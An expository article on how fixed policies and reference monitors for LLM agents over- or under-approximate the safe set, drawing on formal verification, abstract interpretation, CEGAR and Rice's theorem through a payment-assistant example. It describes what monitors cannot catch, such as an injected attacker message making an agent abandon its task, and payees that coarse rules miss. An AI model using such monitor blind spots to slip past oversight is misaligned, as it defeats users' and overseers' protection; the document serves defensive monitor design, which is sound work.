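# Over- and Under-Approximation in Fixed Models of Safety: The Coverage Trade-off and the Limits of Expressiveness

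## Behaviours, abstractions and fixed policies

Over-approximation and under-approximation are terms from formal verification, the field of computer science that aims to prove facts about programs. An over-approximation of a set contains every member of the set and possibly more, while an under-approximation contains only members of the set and possibly misses some. Verification tools use these approximations because they cannot compute the exact set of things a program might do. Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis* traces this limit to the work of Turing and Rice, which showed that every interesting property of how programs in common languages behave is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for all programs.

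Work on AI agents now uses the same vocabulary to describe policies, which are sets of rules about what an agent may do. A policy sorts behaviours into kinds and permits or forbids each kind. If one kind includes both harmless and harmful behaviour, either choice will be wrong for some of that behaviour. This point is easy to misapply, partly because people who verify programs and people who write policies use "over-approximate" for opposite mistakes.

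### Agents, tool calls and monitors

An LLM agent couples a large language model (LLM), which generates text, to tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world, such as a bank balance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. A control program gives the model the user's request and the record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of a function's name and the values to run it with. The control program runs the function and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) divides the same loop into a planner, which proposes actions, and an executor, which carries them out.

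A reference monitor is a program outside the agent that checks each action the agent proposes against a policy before the action takes effect. The idea is decades older than LLMs. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *general reference monitor concept* in its glossary as the properties any mechanism needs to enforce a constraint. Traditionally, the monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test completely. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the idea to agents by treating the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, so the protection doesn't depend on the model detecting instructions planted in an email.

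A fixed policy is a set of rules that is written before the agent receives its task and does not change while the agent runs. Tsai and Bagdasarian used two very simple ones as baselines in their experiments. One forbade every action that changes anything, and the other allowed everything except deletion.

### The safe set, the permitted set and the cells

Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an assistant with a tool `list_transactions`, which reads the user's payment history, and a tool `send_money`. The user asks the assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week.

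A behaviour is a sequence of actions together with the results they return. Suppose the history shows one incoming payment from last week, 40 dollars from Maya. The assistant could read it and then send Maya 40 dollars, send her 400 dollars, or send 40 dollars to an account that isn't in the history. The safe set is the set of behaviours that are in fact acceptable, given everything that bears on them. Of these three behaviours, only the 40-dollar payment to Maya belongs to it. This depends partly on the user's request. If the user had asked for a summary of their inbox, even that payment would be unauthorised and outside the safe set.

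The permitted set $P$ is the set of behaviours that a policy lets through. Ideally, it equals the safe set $S$. A false block is a safe behaviour that the policy stops (in $S$ but not in $P$), and a miss is an unsafe behaviour that the policy lets through (in $P$ but not in $S$).

A fixed policy whose only rule is that no payment may exceed 100 dollars correctly stops the 400-dollar payment. It also lets the assistant send 40 dollars to the unknown account, which is a miss. If the history had shown 180 dollars from Maya, the rule would stop the correct refund, which is a false block. Because one rule can produce both errors, coverage measures both how much of the safe behaviour a policy admits and how much of the unsafe behaviour it excludes. If it measured only the second, a monitor that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

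The 100-dollar rule goes wrong in these cases because it checks only the tool name and the amount, not the payee or the payment history. An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a behaviour, such as these two, and drops the rest. All the behaviours that an abstraction describes in the same way form a cell. For an abstraction that keeps tool names and amounts, "read the history, then send 40 dollars" is one cell, and it contains both the refund to Maya and the transfer to the stranger. A cell like this, which contains both safe and unsafe behaviours, is called a mixed cell. A policy that uses only the abstract description cannot treat two members of a cell differently, so its permitted set is always made up of whole cells.

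A coarser abstraction keeps only the tool names, so all three of the assistant's possible payments fall into the same cell. Security engineers met this problem long before agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider observed that operating systems offer a coarse vocabulary for stating what a program may do, "often forcing security policies to be approximations for what is desired". A policy language's expressiveness is the range of permitted sets it can describe, given what the policy can observe.

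### Soundness and completeness

Program verifiers also use abstractions, but they check whether a whole program can ever do something forbidden, whereas a monitor checks one action at a time.

Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws each possible execution of a program as a curve showing how the values of its variables change over time. The erroneous states form a forbidden zone, and the program is safe if no curve enters it. Nobody can compute all the curves, so abstract interpretation, the theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot worked out in the late 1970s, replaces them with a simpler region that is certain to contain them all. If the region stays outside the forbidden zone, so does every curve, and this proves the program safe. If the region overlaps the zone, the analysis tool raises an alarm, which may be false because the overlap may contain no real curve.

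Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, makes the same point with a grocery bill. Four items cost 9.95, 35.85, 24.95 and 4.85 dollars, which comes to 75.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten gives a total of 90. The rounded total is easier to work out mentally and can never be too low. A shopper with 100 dollars can therefore rely on it to know they have enough, but a shopper with 80 dollars who relies on it will put something back even though they could pay for everything.

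A verifier is sound if it passes only programs that really are safe, and complete if it passes every safe program. Rounding up is sound in this sense and not complete. Testing fails in the opposite way. It examines some of the curves and leaves out the rest, so it can overlook an error. (Cousot speaks of an "absence of coverage" here, meaning executions that the method never examined. That is a different use of the word from a policy's coverage.)

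"Sound" does not always mean this. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, a set of slides on program analysis, Smaragdakis defines it as "analysis claim implies truth", and the claim depends on the tool. For a verifier, the claim is that a program has no errors, so a sound verifier misses none. For a bug finder, it is that a particular bug is real, so a sound bug finder raises no false alarms, though it may miss many bugs. A sound verifier is therefore a complete bug finder. According to the abstract of a talk on the subject at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, people normally call a static analysis sound if it catches all bugs, and a dynamic analysis, which runs the program, sound if it warns only of real ones.

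In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer finds the same ambiguity in a bank's refusal of a traveller's legitimate card payment. The refusal is a failure of completeness for the bank, which wants to stop fraud, but a failure of soundness for the customer, who expects the card to pay when there is credit. Meyer concludes that neither word has a meaning until someone decides which cases are desirable and which are violations. For agent policies, it is simpler to speak instead of misses and false blocks, which Meyer calls "missed violations" and "false alarms".

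### Which set, and in which direction

The term "over-approximation" is more confusing than "soundness" because it sounds as if it names one kind of error. To a verification researcher, it suggests excess caution, where a tool rejects a good program because it allowed for executions that cannot happen. Tiffany and colleagues use it for a policy that is too lax. They write that a stateless policy, such as a plain list of allowed tools, "over-approximates". The set being approximated here is the set of appropriate behaviours, so anything the policy adds to it is inappropriate behaviour that the policy allows.

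Both usages are correct, and a line of set notation shows why they point in opposite directions. Let $E$ be the set of behaviours that a program can produce. The program is safe if

$$E \subseteq S.$$

A verifier cannot compute $E$, so it checks a larger set instead. This makes the inclusion $E \subseteq S$ harder to satisfy, and some safe programs fail verification. A policy $P$ replaces $S$ on the right-hand side, and a monitor keeps the agent's behaviour inside $P$. This is meant to keep the behaviour inside $S$ too, but if $P$ is larger than $S$, the inclusion is easier to satisfy and the monitor allows some unsafe behaviour.

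| Set approximated | Direction | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can do | Over | The verifier rejects a safe program (false alarm) |
| What a program can do | Under | The check overlooks a real error, as testing can |
| Safe behaviours, by what a policy permits | Over | The policy lets unsafe behaviour through (miss) |
| Safe behaviours, by what a policy permits | Under | The policy stops safe behaviour (false block) |
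| Unsafe behaviours, by what a policy forbids | Over | The policy stops safe behaviour (false block) |
| Unsafe behaviours, by what a policy forbids | Under | The policy lets unsafe behaviour through (miss) |

The last two pairs of rows describe the same policies in two ways. Meyer notes that an analysis that never passes a violation under-approximates the desirable cases and therefore over-approximates the violations. A strict policy can thus be called an under-approximation or an over-approximation, depending on whether the term refers to what the policy permits or what it forbids.

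From here on, we always name the set being over- or under-approximated. "The policy over-approximates the safe set" means that $P$ contains all of $S$, so there are no false blocks but there may be misses. The table gives the error that each direction makes possible, but that error need not occur, because an approximation can be exact. Many policies neither over- nor under-approximate the safe set. For example, the 100-dollar rule excludes some safe behaviours and allows some unsafe ones.

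### Safety properties

"Safety" has a technical meaning as well, and it is narrower than the everyday one. A property, in this literature, is a set of executions, namely those that comply with some requirement. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in 1977. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this formally. A property $Q$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$ outside $Q$, there is a number $i$ such that

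$$\sigma_i\,\beta \notin Q \quad \text{for every continuation } \beta,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. Every violation, in other words, shows itself after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "The assistant never pays anyone who is absent from the payment history" is a safety property. If the assistant breaks the rule, it does so at one identifiable call. The definition is indifferent to how bad the bad thing is, and one of Alpern and Schneider's own examples is serving requests in the order in which they arrive.

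"The assistant eventually sends the refund" is a liveness property. No finite stretch of behaviour can show that the requirement has failed, because the assistant could still send the money however long it has waited. With a deadline of, say, ten actions, the requirement becomes a safety property, because ten actions without a refund violate it. Schneider likewise counts the availability of a resource as a safety property only when there is a maximum waiting time.

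The distinction matters for monitors because they have to judge unfinished behaviours. Schneider proved that a mechanism that sees only the steps taken so far, and works by halting the program, can enforce only safety properties. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for their system. If an attacker's message persuades the agent to give up on the task, no forbidden call occurs and the monitor has nothing to stop. An assistant that reads the payment history and then quits has behaved safely in this sense, even though it hasn't sent the user's refund.

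### Two senses of "static"

"Static" means different things in verification and agent security. In verification, static analysis is reasoning about a program without running it. Schneider includes compilers and theorem-provers in this category because they use a representation of the program to draw conclusions about all its possible executions. In agent security, Tiffany and colleagues call a policy static when its rules are set in advance, so a static policy is the same as a fixed policy. A monitor still consults it at every action while the agent is running.

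A fixed policy can still have memory. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. The rule never changes, but what it allows depends on what the program has already done.

The two kinds of check also use different information. A static analysis has to account for every possible execution, including every amount and payee that might occur, and this is where undecidability forces it to approximate. A monitor deals with one execution. It has no information about the future or about what the agent might have done instead, but when the assistant calls `send_money`, the call contains the amount, and comparing 40 with 100 is decidable. The 100-dollar rule lets the stranger's payment through because it doesn't check the payee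 or the payment history, and because whoever wrote it could not know what the user would ask for.

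## Why one abstraction admits unsafe behaviour or blocks safe behaviour

The 100-dollar rule cannot separate the refund to Maya from the transfer to the stranger, because both fall in the same mixed cell. A short argument about sets shows where the errors of any such policy must fall and when the policy can avoid errors entirely.

### Rounding the safe set up or down

Each behaviour lies in exactly one cell, and a policy that reads only the abstract description permits or forbids whole cells. The permitted set $P$ is therefore a union of cells. The safe set $S$ need not be one, but it always lies between two such unions. Let $\underline{S}$ be the union of the cells that lie wholly inside $S$, and let $\overline{S}$ be the union of the cells that have at least one member in $S$. Then

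$$\underline{S} \subseteq S \subseteq \overline{S}.$$

Suppose a policy makes no false blocks. Then $P$ contains every safe behaviour, and because $P$ is a union of whole cells, it contains every cell with a safe member. So $\overline{S} \subseteq P$, and the strictest such policy is $P = \overline{S}$. This policy over-approximates the safe set, and its misses are the unsafe behaviours that share a cell with a safe one.

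Now suppose a policy $P$ makes no misses. It cannot include any cell with an unsafe member, so $P \subseteq \underline{S}$. The most permissive such policy is $P = \underline{S}$, which under-approximates the safe set. Its false blocks are the safe behaviours that share a cell with an unsafe one.

The cells in $\overline{S}$ but not in $\underline{S}$ are exactly the mixed cells, which have both safe and unsafe members. If there are no mixed cells, both sets equal $S$, and the policy $P = S$ makes no errors. If there is at least one, a policy free of both errors would need $\overline{S} \subseteq P \subseteq \underline{S}$, which is impossible because $\overline{S}$ is the larger set.

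Tiffany and colleagues work out one of these upper bounds for the refund request. The tightest plain list of allowed tools that admits every appropriate behaviour contains `list_transactions` and `send_money`, which gives $\overline{S}$ for an abstraction that keeps only tool names. The list blocks irrelevant tools such as `send_email`, but it allows a payment of any amount to any account.

### When the trade-off disappears

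The argument requires a mixed cell, one that contains both safe and unsafe behaviour, and an abstraction can drop a lot of detail without creating one. If an assistant's only job is to summarise an inbox, no payment is ever appropriate. A list of allowed tools that omits `send_money` then prevents every theft without blocking anything the assistant should do, even though the list ignores amounts, payees and history.

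Undecidability rules out a program verifier that is sound and complete for all programs, but *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the theory, points out that industry uses tools with very few or no false alarms for specific families of programs and properties. The impossibility result applies to programs in general, and a given family may contain few of the hard cases.

A mixed cell can also be harmless in practice, because users do not need every safe behaviour. Suppose the assistant sends Maya 40 dollars without first reading the payment history, and by luck gets the payee and amount right. This is a safe behaviour, and it shares a cell with plenty of thefts if the abstraction records only which tools the agent called and in what order. A policy that forbids payments before the history has come back makes a false block here, but the user loses nothing, since the assistant can read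 the history and then pay. Let $N \subseteq S$ be the set of behaviours that the user needs the policy to allow. A policy can permit all of $N$ and nothing unsafe exactly when

$$\overline{N} \subseteq S,$$

that is, when no cell contains both a needed behaviour and an unsafe one. This is a weaker demand than having no mixed cells.

But a policy can easily do worse than the argument requires. A policy that permits one mixed cell and forbids another makes both errors, as the 100-dollar rule does. A careless author can also add avoidable errors by forbidding a wholly safe cell or permitting a wholly unsafe one.

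### A thousand payments

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 950 are appropriate and 50 are thefts. The policy checks only whether each payment is below 500 dollars.

| Amount | Appropriate | Thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 dollars | 900 | 20 |
| 500 dollars or more | 50 | 30 |

Each cell contains both safe and unsafe payments, so $\underline{S}$ is empty and $\overline{S}$ contains all 1,000 payments. Of the four possible policies, only the one that forbids every payment has no misses, and only the one that permits every payment has no false blocks.

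| Policy | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Permit every payment | 50 | 0 |
| Permit only payments below 500 dollars | 20 | 50 |
| Permit only payments of 500 dollars or more | 30 | 900 |
| Forbid every payment | 0 | 950 |

The third policy is worse than the second on both counts, so nobody would choose it. Choosing among the other three means deciding how bad a theft is compared with a false block. Moving from "permit everything" to the 500-dollar limit prevents 30 thefts but adds 50 false blocks, which is worthwhile if a theft is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false block. Moving from the limit to a complete ban prevents another 20 thefts but blocks another 900 good payments, so a theft would have to be at least 45 times as bad. The limit may be the right choice even though it results in more total mistakes than permitting everything (70 against 50).

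There is no fifth deterministic policy. The policy receives one of two inputs and returns one of two answers, which makes $2^2 = 4$ possible rules. A programmer could write the policy in a language with loops, arithmetic and pattern matching, and the program could run to thousands of lines. It would still receive "below 500" or "500 or more", return the same answer each time it received the same input, and so match one of the four rows. (A rule that tosses a coin can have average error counts that fall between the rows, but the coin carries no information about which payments are thefts.)

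To apply a rule such as "at most three payments a day", the monitor has to read how many payments the agent has already made that day. That count is a second fact about the payment, so the rule is not a counterexample.

### Richer languages and new observations

People call a policy language "more expressive" for two different reasons, and only one of them can help with the thousand payments.

In the first sense, a language is richer if it can describe more unions of the same cells. This can matter a lot. For example, an assistant might have two tools, `refund` and `pay_invoice`, and two sorts of payee, customers and suppliers. Refunds to customers and invoice payments to suppliers are safe, while the other two combinations are unsafe. The policy reads both the tool and the sort of payee, which gives four cells, none of them mixed.

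Now suppose that the policy language offers only a list of allowed tools and a separate list of allowed payees. The policy's author cannot state the right rule in this language. If the lists include both tools and both payees, the policy permits the two unsafe combinations, and deleting any entry blocks one of the safe ones. A language with "and" and "or" can express the rule without giving the monitor any more information. So the absence of mixed cells guarantees that an error-free permitted set exists, but not that the policy language can describe it.

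In the second sense, a policy becomes more expressive when it can read something new. A new observation can split a cell, which no logic over the old observations can do. Suppose the policy for the thousand payments also reads whether the payee appears in the user's payment history, and the payments divide as follows.

| Amount | Payee in the history | Appropriate | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 dollars | Yes | 870 | 2 |
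| Below 500 dollars | No | 30 | 18 |
| 500 dollars or more | Yes | 45 | 0 |
| 500 dollars or more | No | 5 | 30 |

There are now four cells and 16 policies. A policy that permits payments only to payees in the history makes 2 misses and 35 false blocks, compared with 20 misses and 50 false blocks for the 500-dollar limit, and its rule is no more complicated. Three of the four cells are still mixed, and whether further splitting would ever eliminate the mixed cells is a question of refinement.

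Tiffany and colleagues use "expressiveness" for both what a policy language can state and what information a policy can read. They write that the expressiveness of the policy language limits how close a policy can come to the ideal, but they also say a tool list falls short because it cannot refer to runtime context, which is a lack of information. Their own system addresses both limits. A policy can store the result of `list_transactions` in a variable, which gives it new information, and the language lets it compare the payee of a later payment against that variable. Neither would be much use alone in this case. It would help someone building a different system to know which of the two is missing, because a more powerful language does not help a monitor that still reads only tool names.

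### Abstraction and concretisation

The Cousots' theory of abstract interpretation describes this kind of rounding with a pair of functions. The abstraction function $\alpha$ takes a set of concrete things to a description of the set, and the concretisation function $\gamma$ takes a description back to everything that fits it. Both must preserve order, so that a larger set never gets a narrower description. In the standard definition, which *On the Use of Quasiorders in Formal Language Theory* (2020) sets out, they must also fit together:

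$$\alpha(X) \leq a \iff X \subseteq \gamma(a).$$

Here $a$ is any description, and $\alpha(X) \leq a$ means that $a$ is at least as broad as the description of $X$. Such a pair is a Galois connection. The condition makes $\alpha(X)$ the narrowest description that fits everything in $X$.

For a policy, $\alpha(X)$ is the set of descriptions that occur among the behaviours in $X$, and $\gamma(D)$ is the set of behaviours whose description belongs to $D$. Going from $S$ to its descriptions and back gives every behaviour that shares a description with some safe behaviour, so

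$$\gamma(\alpha(S)) = \overline{S}.$$

In their lecture course *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) call a set expressible if this round trip returns it unchanged. The sets a policy can permit are exactly the expressible ones, at least when the language can describe every union of cells. An error-free policy exists when the safe set is expressible.

Zdzisław Pawlak's rough set theory, which dates from 1982, uses the same two bounds for objects that the available data cannot tell apart. Its lower and upper approximations of a set are $\underline{S}$ and $\overline{S}$. A recent paper on the algebra of these sets, *Characterising regular double Stone and pseudocomplemented Kleene algebras in completions of rough sets* (2026), notes that the approximation operators themselves form Galois connections. When the objects fall into cells, the connection is

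$$\overline{N} \subseteq S \iff N \subseteq \underline{S}.$$

The left side is the condition for permitting every needed behaviour and no unsafe behaviour. Someone can use the right side to check this condition one behaviour at a time, by asking whether each needed behaviour lies in a wholly safe cell.

### Signs and intervals

Program verifiers apply the same rounding to the states that a program can reach. Bruni and Gori ask whether a short function ever reads outside an array. In slightly rearranged form, it is:

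```
a = 0
if n >= 10:
    n = n - 5
else:
    n = n + 1
    a = n
a = max(0, a - n)
return x[a]
```

The array `x` has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and `n` starts as any whole number from 0 upwards. The function is safe if `a` lies between 0 and 9 at the last line, and `a` is always 0 there. If the first branch runs, `a - n` is negative, so the maximum is 0. If the second branch runs, `a` and `n` are equal, so their difference is 0.

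A sign analysis records only whether each variable is negative, zero or positive, while an interval analysis records its lowest and highest possible values. The table shows how both analyses work through the function.

| Point in the function | True values | Signs | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first branch | $a = 0$, $n \geq 5$ | $a$ zero, $n$ unknown | $a \in [0,0]$, $n \in [5,\infty)$ |
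| End of the second branch | $a = n$, from 1 to 10 | both positive | $a \in [1,10]$, $n \in [1,10]$ |
| Where the branches meet | either of the above | $a$ zero or positive, $n$ unknown | $a \in [0,10]$, $n \in [1,\infty)$ |
| After taking the maximum | $a = 0$ | $a$ zero or positive | $a \in [0,9]$ |

In the first branch, the sign analysis cannot determine the sign of `n`, because a positive number minus 5 can have any sign. Its final result for the index is "zero or positive", which includes the true index 0 but also the index 10, which would be an error, so it must raise a false alarm. The interval analysis ends with the index range $[0,9]$ and proves the function safe.

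Intervals only just succeed here. They allow `a - n` to be as large as $10 - 1 = 9$, because they do not record that `a` and `n` are equal in the second branch. If the array had nine entries, the interval analysis would also raise a false alarm, although `a` would still always be 0.

Cells give a single best answer whether a set is rounded up or down, but intervals may have no best answer when rounding down, because the union of two intervals is usually not an interval. For example, the smallest interval containing the numbers 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 is $[1,9]$, but $[1,3]$ and $[7,9]$ both fit inside the set and neither contains the other. Ascari, Bruni and Gori observe in *Limits and Difficulties in the Design of Under-Approximation Abstract Domains* that abstract interpretation can in principle handle under-approximations, but that researchers have made few attempts to use it this way.

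### Why verifiers and bug finders choose opposite errors

An approximate tool will usually make some mistakes, so its designers have to decide which kind to accept. The choice depends on how people use the output. A verifier guarantees that a program has no errors of a certain kind. A single missed error makes that guarantee false, while a false alarm only prevents the verifier from giving it. A bug finder produces a list of things to fix. If it misses a bug, the programmer is no worse off than before, but every false alarm wastes someone's time.

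In *Extended Static Checking*, Detlefs, Leino and colleagues (1998) call an unsound full-scale verifier "an oxymoron", but they treat the amount of unsoundness in their own checker, which looks for specific errors such as out-of-range array indices, as a matter of engineering judgement. Nobody expects such a tool to find every error, so they judge its usefulness by weighing the errors it does find against the resources needed to run it. They are also more interested in failed proofs than in successful ones, because a failed proof points to a possible bug.

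ESC/Java, the follow-up tool for Java, makes both kinds of error by design. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues, 2002) explains why. By default the tool follows a loop through one pass and then checks the loop's condition once more, so it misses errors that occur only in later passes. When Flanagan and colleagues tried two passes on a 41,000-line program, the check took 20 per cent longer and gave one new warning that looked interesting. Five passes doubled the time and gave no new genuine warnings. The tool also ignores arithmetic overflow, where adding two positive numbers produces a negative one, because accounting for it led to many spurious warnings.

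The false alarms have other causes. ESC/Java checks one routine at a time and relies on the written specifications of the routines it calls, so it can warn of something that a specification allows but the code never does. It also lets its theorem prover report a possible counterexample that more work would have ruled out, because this produces more reports in the time available. Despite the false alarms, the tool seems to have been useful to at least one pair of users. Allan Heydon and Marc Najork, who had no part in building it, spent about six hours applying it to 7,000 lines of their web crawler. ESC/Java found a bug in a hash table that testing had missed, because the faulty code normally ran only when the table was nearly full and the bug could occur only if there was an empty slot.

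ESC/Java reached its compromise by trial. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, published in 2020, gives bug finding a theory of its own. Bruni and Gori present it beside Tony Hoare's older logic for proving programs correct. Let $\mathrm{post}(p)$ be the set of states that a program can reach when it starts from a state in $p$. A statement in Hoare's logic says that a set $q$ over-approximates the reachable states, and one in O'Hearn's says that $q$ under-approximates them:

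$$\text{Hoare: } \mathrm{post}(p) \subseteq q \qquad\qquad \text{O'Hearn: } q \subseteq \mathrm{post}(p).$$

One of their examples is a program that sets $y$ to 42 if $x$ is even and otherwise does nothing. If $y$ starts at 0, the program can end with $x$ even and $y = 42$, or with $x$ odd and $y = 0$. "$y$ is 0 or 42" is a valid Hoare-style conclusion, but it also covers $x$ odd with $y = 42$, which never happens. If that combination were an error, an analysis based on this conclusion would raise a false alarm. "$x$ is even and $y = 42$" is a valid conclusion in O'Hearn's logic, since the program can reach every state it describes. It leaves out odd values of $x$, so an analysis that stopped there would miss any bug that occurs when $x$ is odd.

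The two logics therefore allow different shortcuts. Someone proving correctness may drop details along each path through the program but has to consider every path. Someone looking for bugs may skip whole paths but has to keep the details of the ones they follow, or they might report a state that the program never reaches. Skipping paths makes the method practical for very large programs. Le, Raad and their co-workers (2022) built a tool called Pulse-X on the bug-finding logic and found 15 new, later confirmed bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

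Commercial software development adds another reason to avoid false alarms. Bruni and Gori give the example of Facebook, where developers submit more than 100,000 code changes a week and a tool that keeps raising false alarms loses credibility. They list "do not spam the developers!" among the design principles.

Neither convention suits a monitor that must allow or block each of the thousand payments. If it followed the verifier's rule of never missing a theft, it would block every payment, including the 950 good ones. If it followed the bug finder's rule of never stopping a good payment, it would let all 50 thefts through. A monitor's mistakes also take effect immediately, whereas a programmer can look at a warning and dismiss it.

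The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. In the system that Tsai and Bagdasarian designed, when the monitor denies an action, it gives the planner a reason, and the planner can propose a different action or ask the user to confirm. A different action helps only if some way of doing the task lies in a permitted cell. Asking the user can help even if every way of doing the task is blocked, because the user knows whom they meant to pay, which is information that was never in the policy.

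## Refining the abstraction, and why refinement has no general end

In the example of the thousand payments, checking whether the payee appeared in the payment history split two cells into four, and three of the four were still mixed. If we keep splitting until every behaviour has its own cell, no mixed cells remain, but the abstraction no longer simplifies anything. The question is whether a modest number of well-chosen splits is enough. For programs, researchers have a method that chooses the splits automatically, and they know a good deal about when it stops.

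### Splitting a cell only when it causes a false alarm

The method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed it in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) for model checking, a technique that searches all the states a system can reach. Its cells are groups of program states rather than groups of behaviours, as in a policy. The loop has four steps.

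1. Build a coarse abstraction from the conditions that appear in the program and in the property to be checked. Two states share a cell if all these conditions treat them alike.
2. Check the abstract model, which has a step from cell A to cell B whenever some state in A can move to some state in B. If no path through the cells leads to an error, the program is safe and the loop ends.
3. If a path does lead to an error, try to follow it with real states. If a real execution follows it to the end, the bug is real and the loop ends.
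4. If no real execution does, the counterexample is spurious. Split the cell where the attempt broke down, and return to step 2.

A spurious counterexample can arise because the abstract model joins steps that no single execution could join. The program may reach one concrete state in abstract state A, while only a different concrete state in A can move on to B.

Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015), in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, use a very short program that also serves to show the loop at work:

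```
x = 9
while x > 0:
    x = x - 2
```

The variable `x` takes the values 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, and then the program stops. Suppose stopping at 0 would be an error, perhaps because a later line divides by `x`. The relevant conditions are $x > 0$ and $x = 0$, so the initial abstraction has three cells: positive, zero and negative.

The abstract model has a step from "positive" to "zero" because 2 is positive and $2 - 2 = 0$, so the first check reports an error. But the real program starts at 9 and moves to 7, so the counterexample is spurious. It arises because the positive cell contains both 9 and 2. The program reaches 9 but cannot get from there to zero in one step, whereas 2 leads to zero but the program never reaches it. Clarke and colleagues call a state like 9 a dead-end state and a state like 2 a bad state. The new abstraction has to put them in different cells.

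One way to do so is to split the positive numbers into odd and even. Subtracting 2 from an odd number gives an odd number, so no number in the odd cell leads to zero. The second check then succeeds, so one refinement is enough to prove the program safe.

Another way is to give 2 a cell of its own. This also separates 9 from 2 and removes the counterexample, but the next check finds a new path from the other positive numbers to 2 and then to zero, because $4 - 2 = 2$. Splitting off 4 leads to the same problem with 6, then 8, then 10. If `x` can be any whole number, the refinement loop never ends, even though the program reaches only six values.

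Clarke and colleagues can guarantee that their refinement loop ends because each variable in their programs has a finite range. Every cell contains at least one state, so the splitting must eventually stop, with either a proof or a real bug. If `x` could be at most 12, for example, splitting off one even number at a time would also work, after six refinements. The guarantee covers properties whose counterexamples are finite paths or loops.

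With infinite ranges, refinement may still succeed. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) cites a result that one common form of refinement converges if the states fall into finitely many groups whose members behave alike from then on. The even numbers don't fall into finitely many such groups, because 2 is one step from zero, 4 is two steps away, and so on. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* (2007) describes a finite-state program on which this kind of refinement continues forever. It works backwards from the error, as the second way of splitting did. According to *Inductive Reachability Witnesses* (2020), CEGAR tools for infinite ranges must risk either running forever or terminating without settling the question. In practice, users set a time limit. If it expires, the program may be correct or incorrect, as *Temporal HAL-API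 Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) notes for C programs.

Choosing a good split is hard even when the loop is certain to end. Fewer cells make the next check cheaper, so the ideal refinement separates the dead-end states from the bad ones with as few new cells as possible. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They illustrate the choice with a cell of nine states, each a pair of values for two variables:

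| | $v_1 = 3$ | $v_1 = 4$ | $v_1 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_2 = 7$ | bad | – | – |
| $v_2 = 8$ | dead end | – | bad |
| $v_2 = 9$ | – | dead end | dead end |

The dashes mark states that are neither, which can go in any cell. The tool abstracts the two variables separately, so it can only group whole rows and whole columns. Separating column 5 from the others and keeping all three rows apart works and gives six cells. Separating column 3 from the others and grouping row 7 with row 9 also works and gives only four. The tool avoids the hard search by treating the dashes as bad states. A fast algorithm can then find the best split for this simplified problem, though that split may have more cells than the original problem needs.

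This shortcut was good enough for an industrial design. Clarke and colleagues applied their CEGAR tool to a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which engineers had already simplified by hand to about 10,600 lines of code with roughly 500 registers. Two leading model checkers failed on this simplified design, but the CEGAR tool needed only three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

### Rice's theorem

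Choosing splits more cleverly would not make the loop settle every question about every program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property if that property depends only on what the program computes and holds for some programs but not others.

Suppose, for example, that an analyser always halted and correctly determined whether a program ever sends money to a stranger. Given any program $Q$ that cannot make payments, we could add a final line that sends the money. The new program pays the stranger if and only if $Q$ finishes, so the analyser would also determine whether $Q$ finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

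The theorem rules out one terminating analysis that is right about every program. An analysis can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. For a program with finitely many states, an exhaustive search would settle the matter, which is why the guarantee of Clarke and colleagues does not conflict with it. (Policies written in a general-purpose programming language run into the same theorem when someone tries to work out what they permit.)

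### Every useful abstraction fails on some program

Rice's theorem does not identify the programs on which a particular analysis goes wrong. Giacobazzi and colleagues study this question one abstraction at a time. They call an abstraction complete for a program $P$ if, for every set $X$ of starting states,

$$\alpha(\llbracket P \rrbracket X) = \llbracket P \rrbracket^{\alpha}\, \alpha(X).$$

Here $\llbracket P \rrbracket X$ is the set of states in which $P$ can finish when it starts from a state in $X$. The analysis $\llbracket P \rrbracket^{\alpha}$ works on descriptions, and replaces each assignment and test in $P$ with the most precise counterpart that the descriptions allow. The left side is the rounded result of running the real program, while the right side is the result of running the analysis on the rounded input. If the two sides are equal, the analysis has lost nothing that its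 descriptions could express. Every alarm is then real, provided that the abstraction can exactly describe the property being checked.

Intervals are not complete for the three-line program. The smallest interval that contains all the values of `x` is $[-1, 9]$. The loop stops when $x \leq 0$, which leaves $[-1, 0]$, so the analysis raises a false alarm about 0. This happens because the actual values of `x` skip from 1 to −1, but the interval includes 0. If the program subtracted 1 each time, the values would have no gaps, and the analysis would give the correct final value, 0.

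Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable. Their theorem assumes that a program has infinitely many possible states and that the abstraction is decidable, meaning an algorithm can compute the description of any single state and decide whether a given state fits the description of any set that a program can list. Under these conditions, the abstraction is complete for all programs only if it is trivial. It must either drop nothing (the identity abstraction) or describe every set of states as "don't know".

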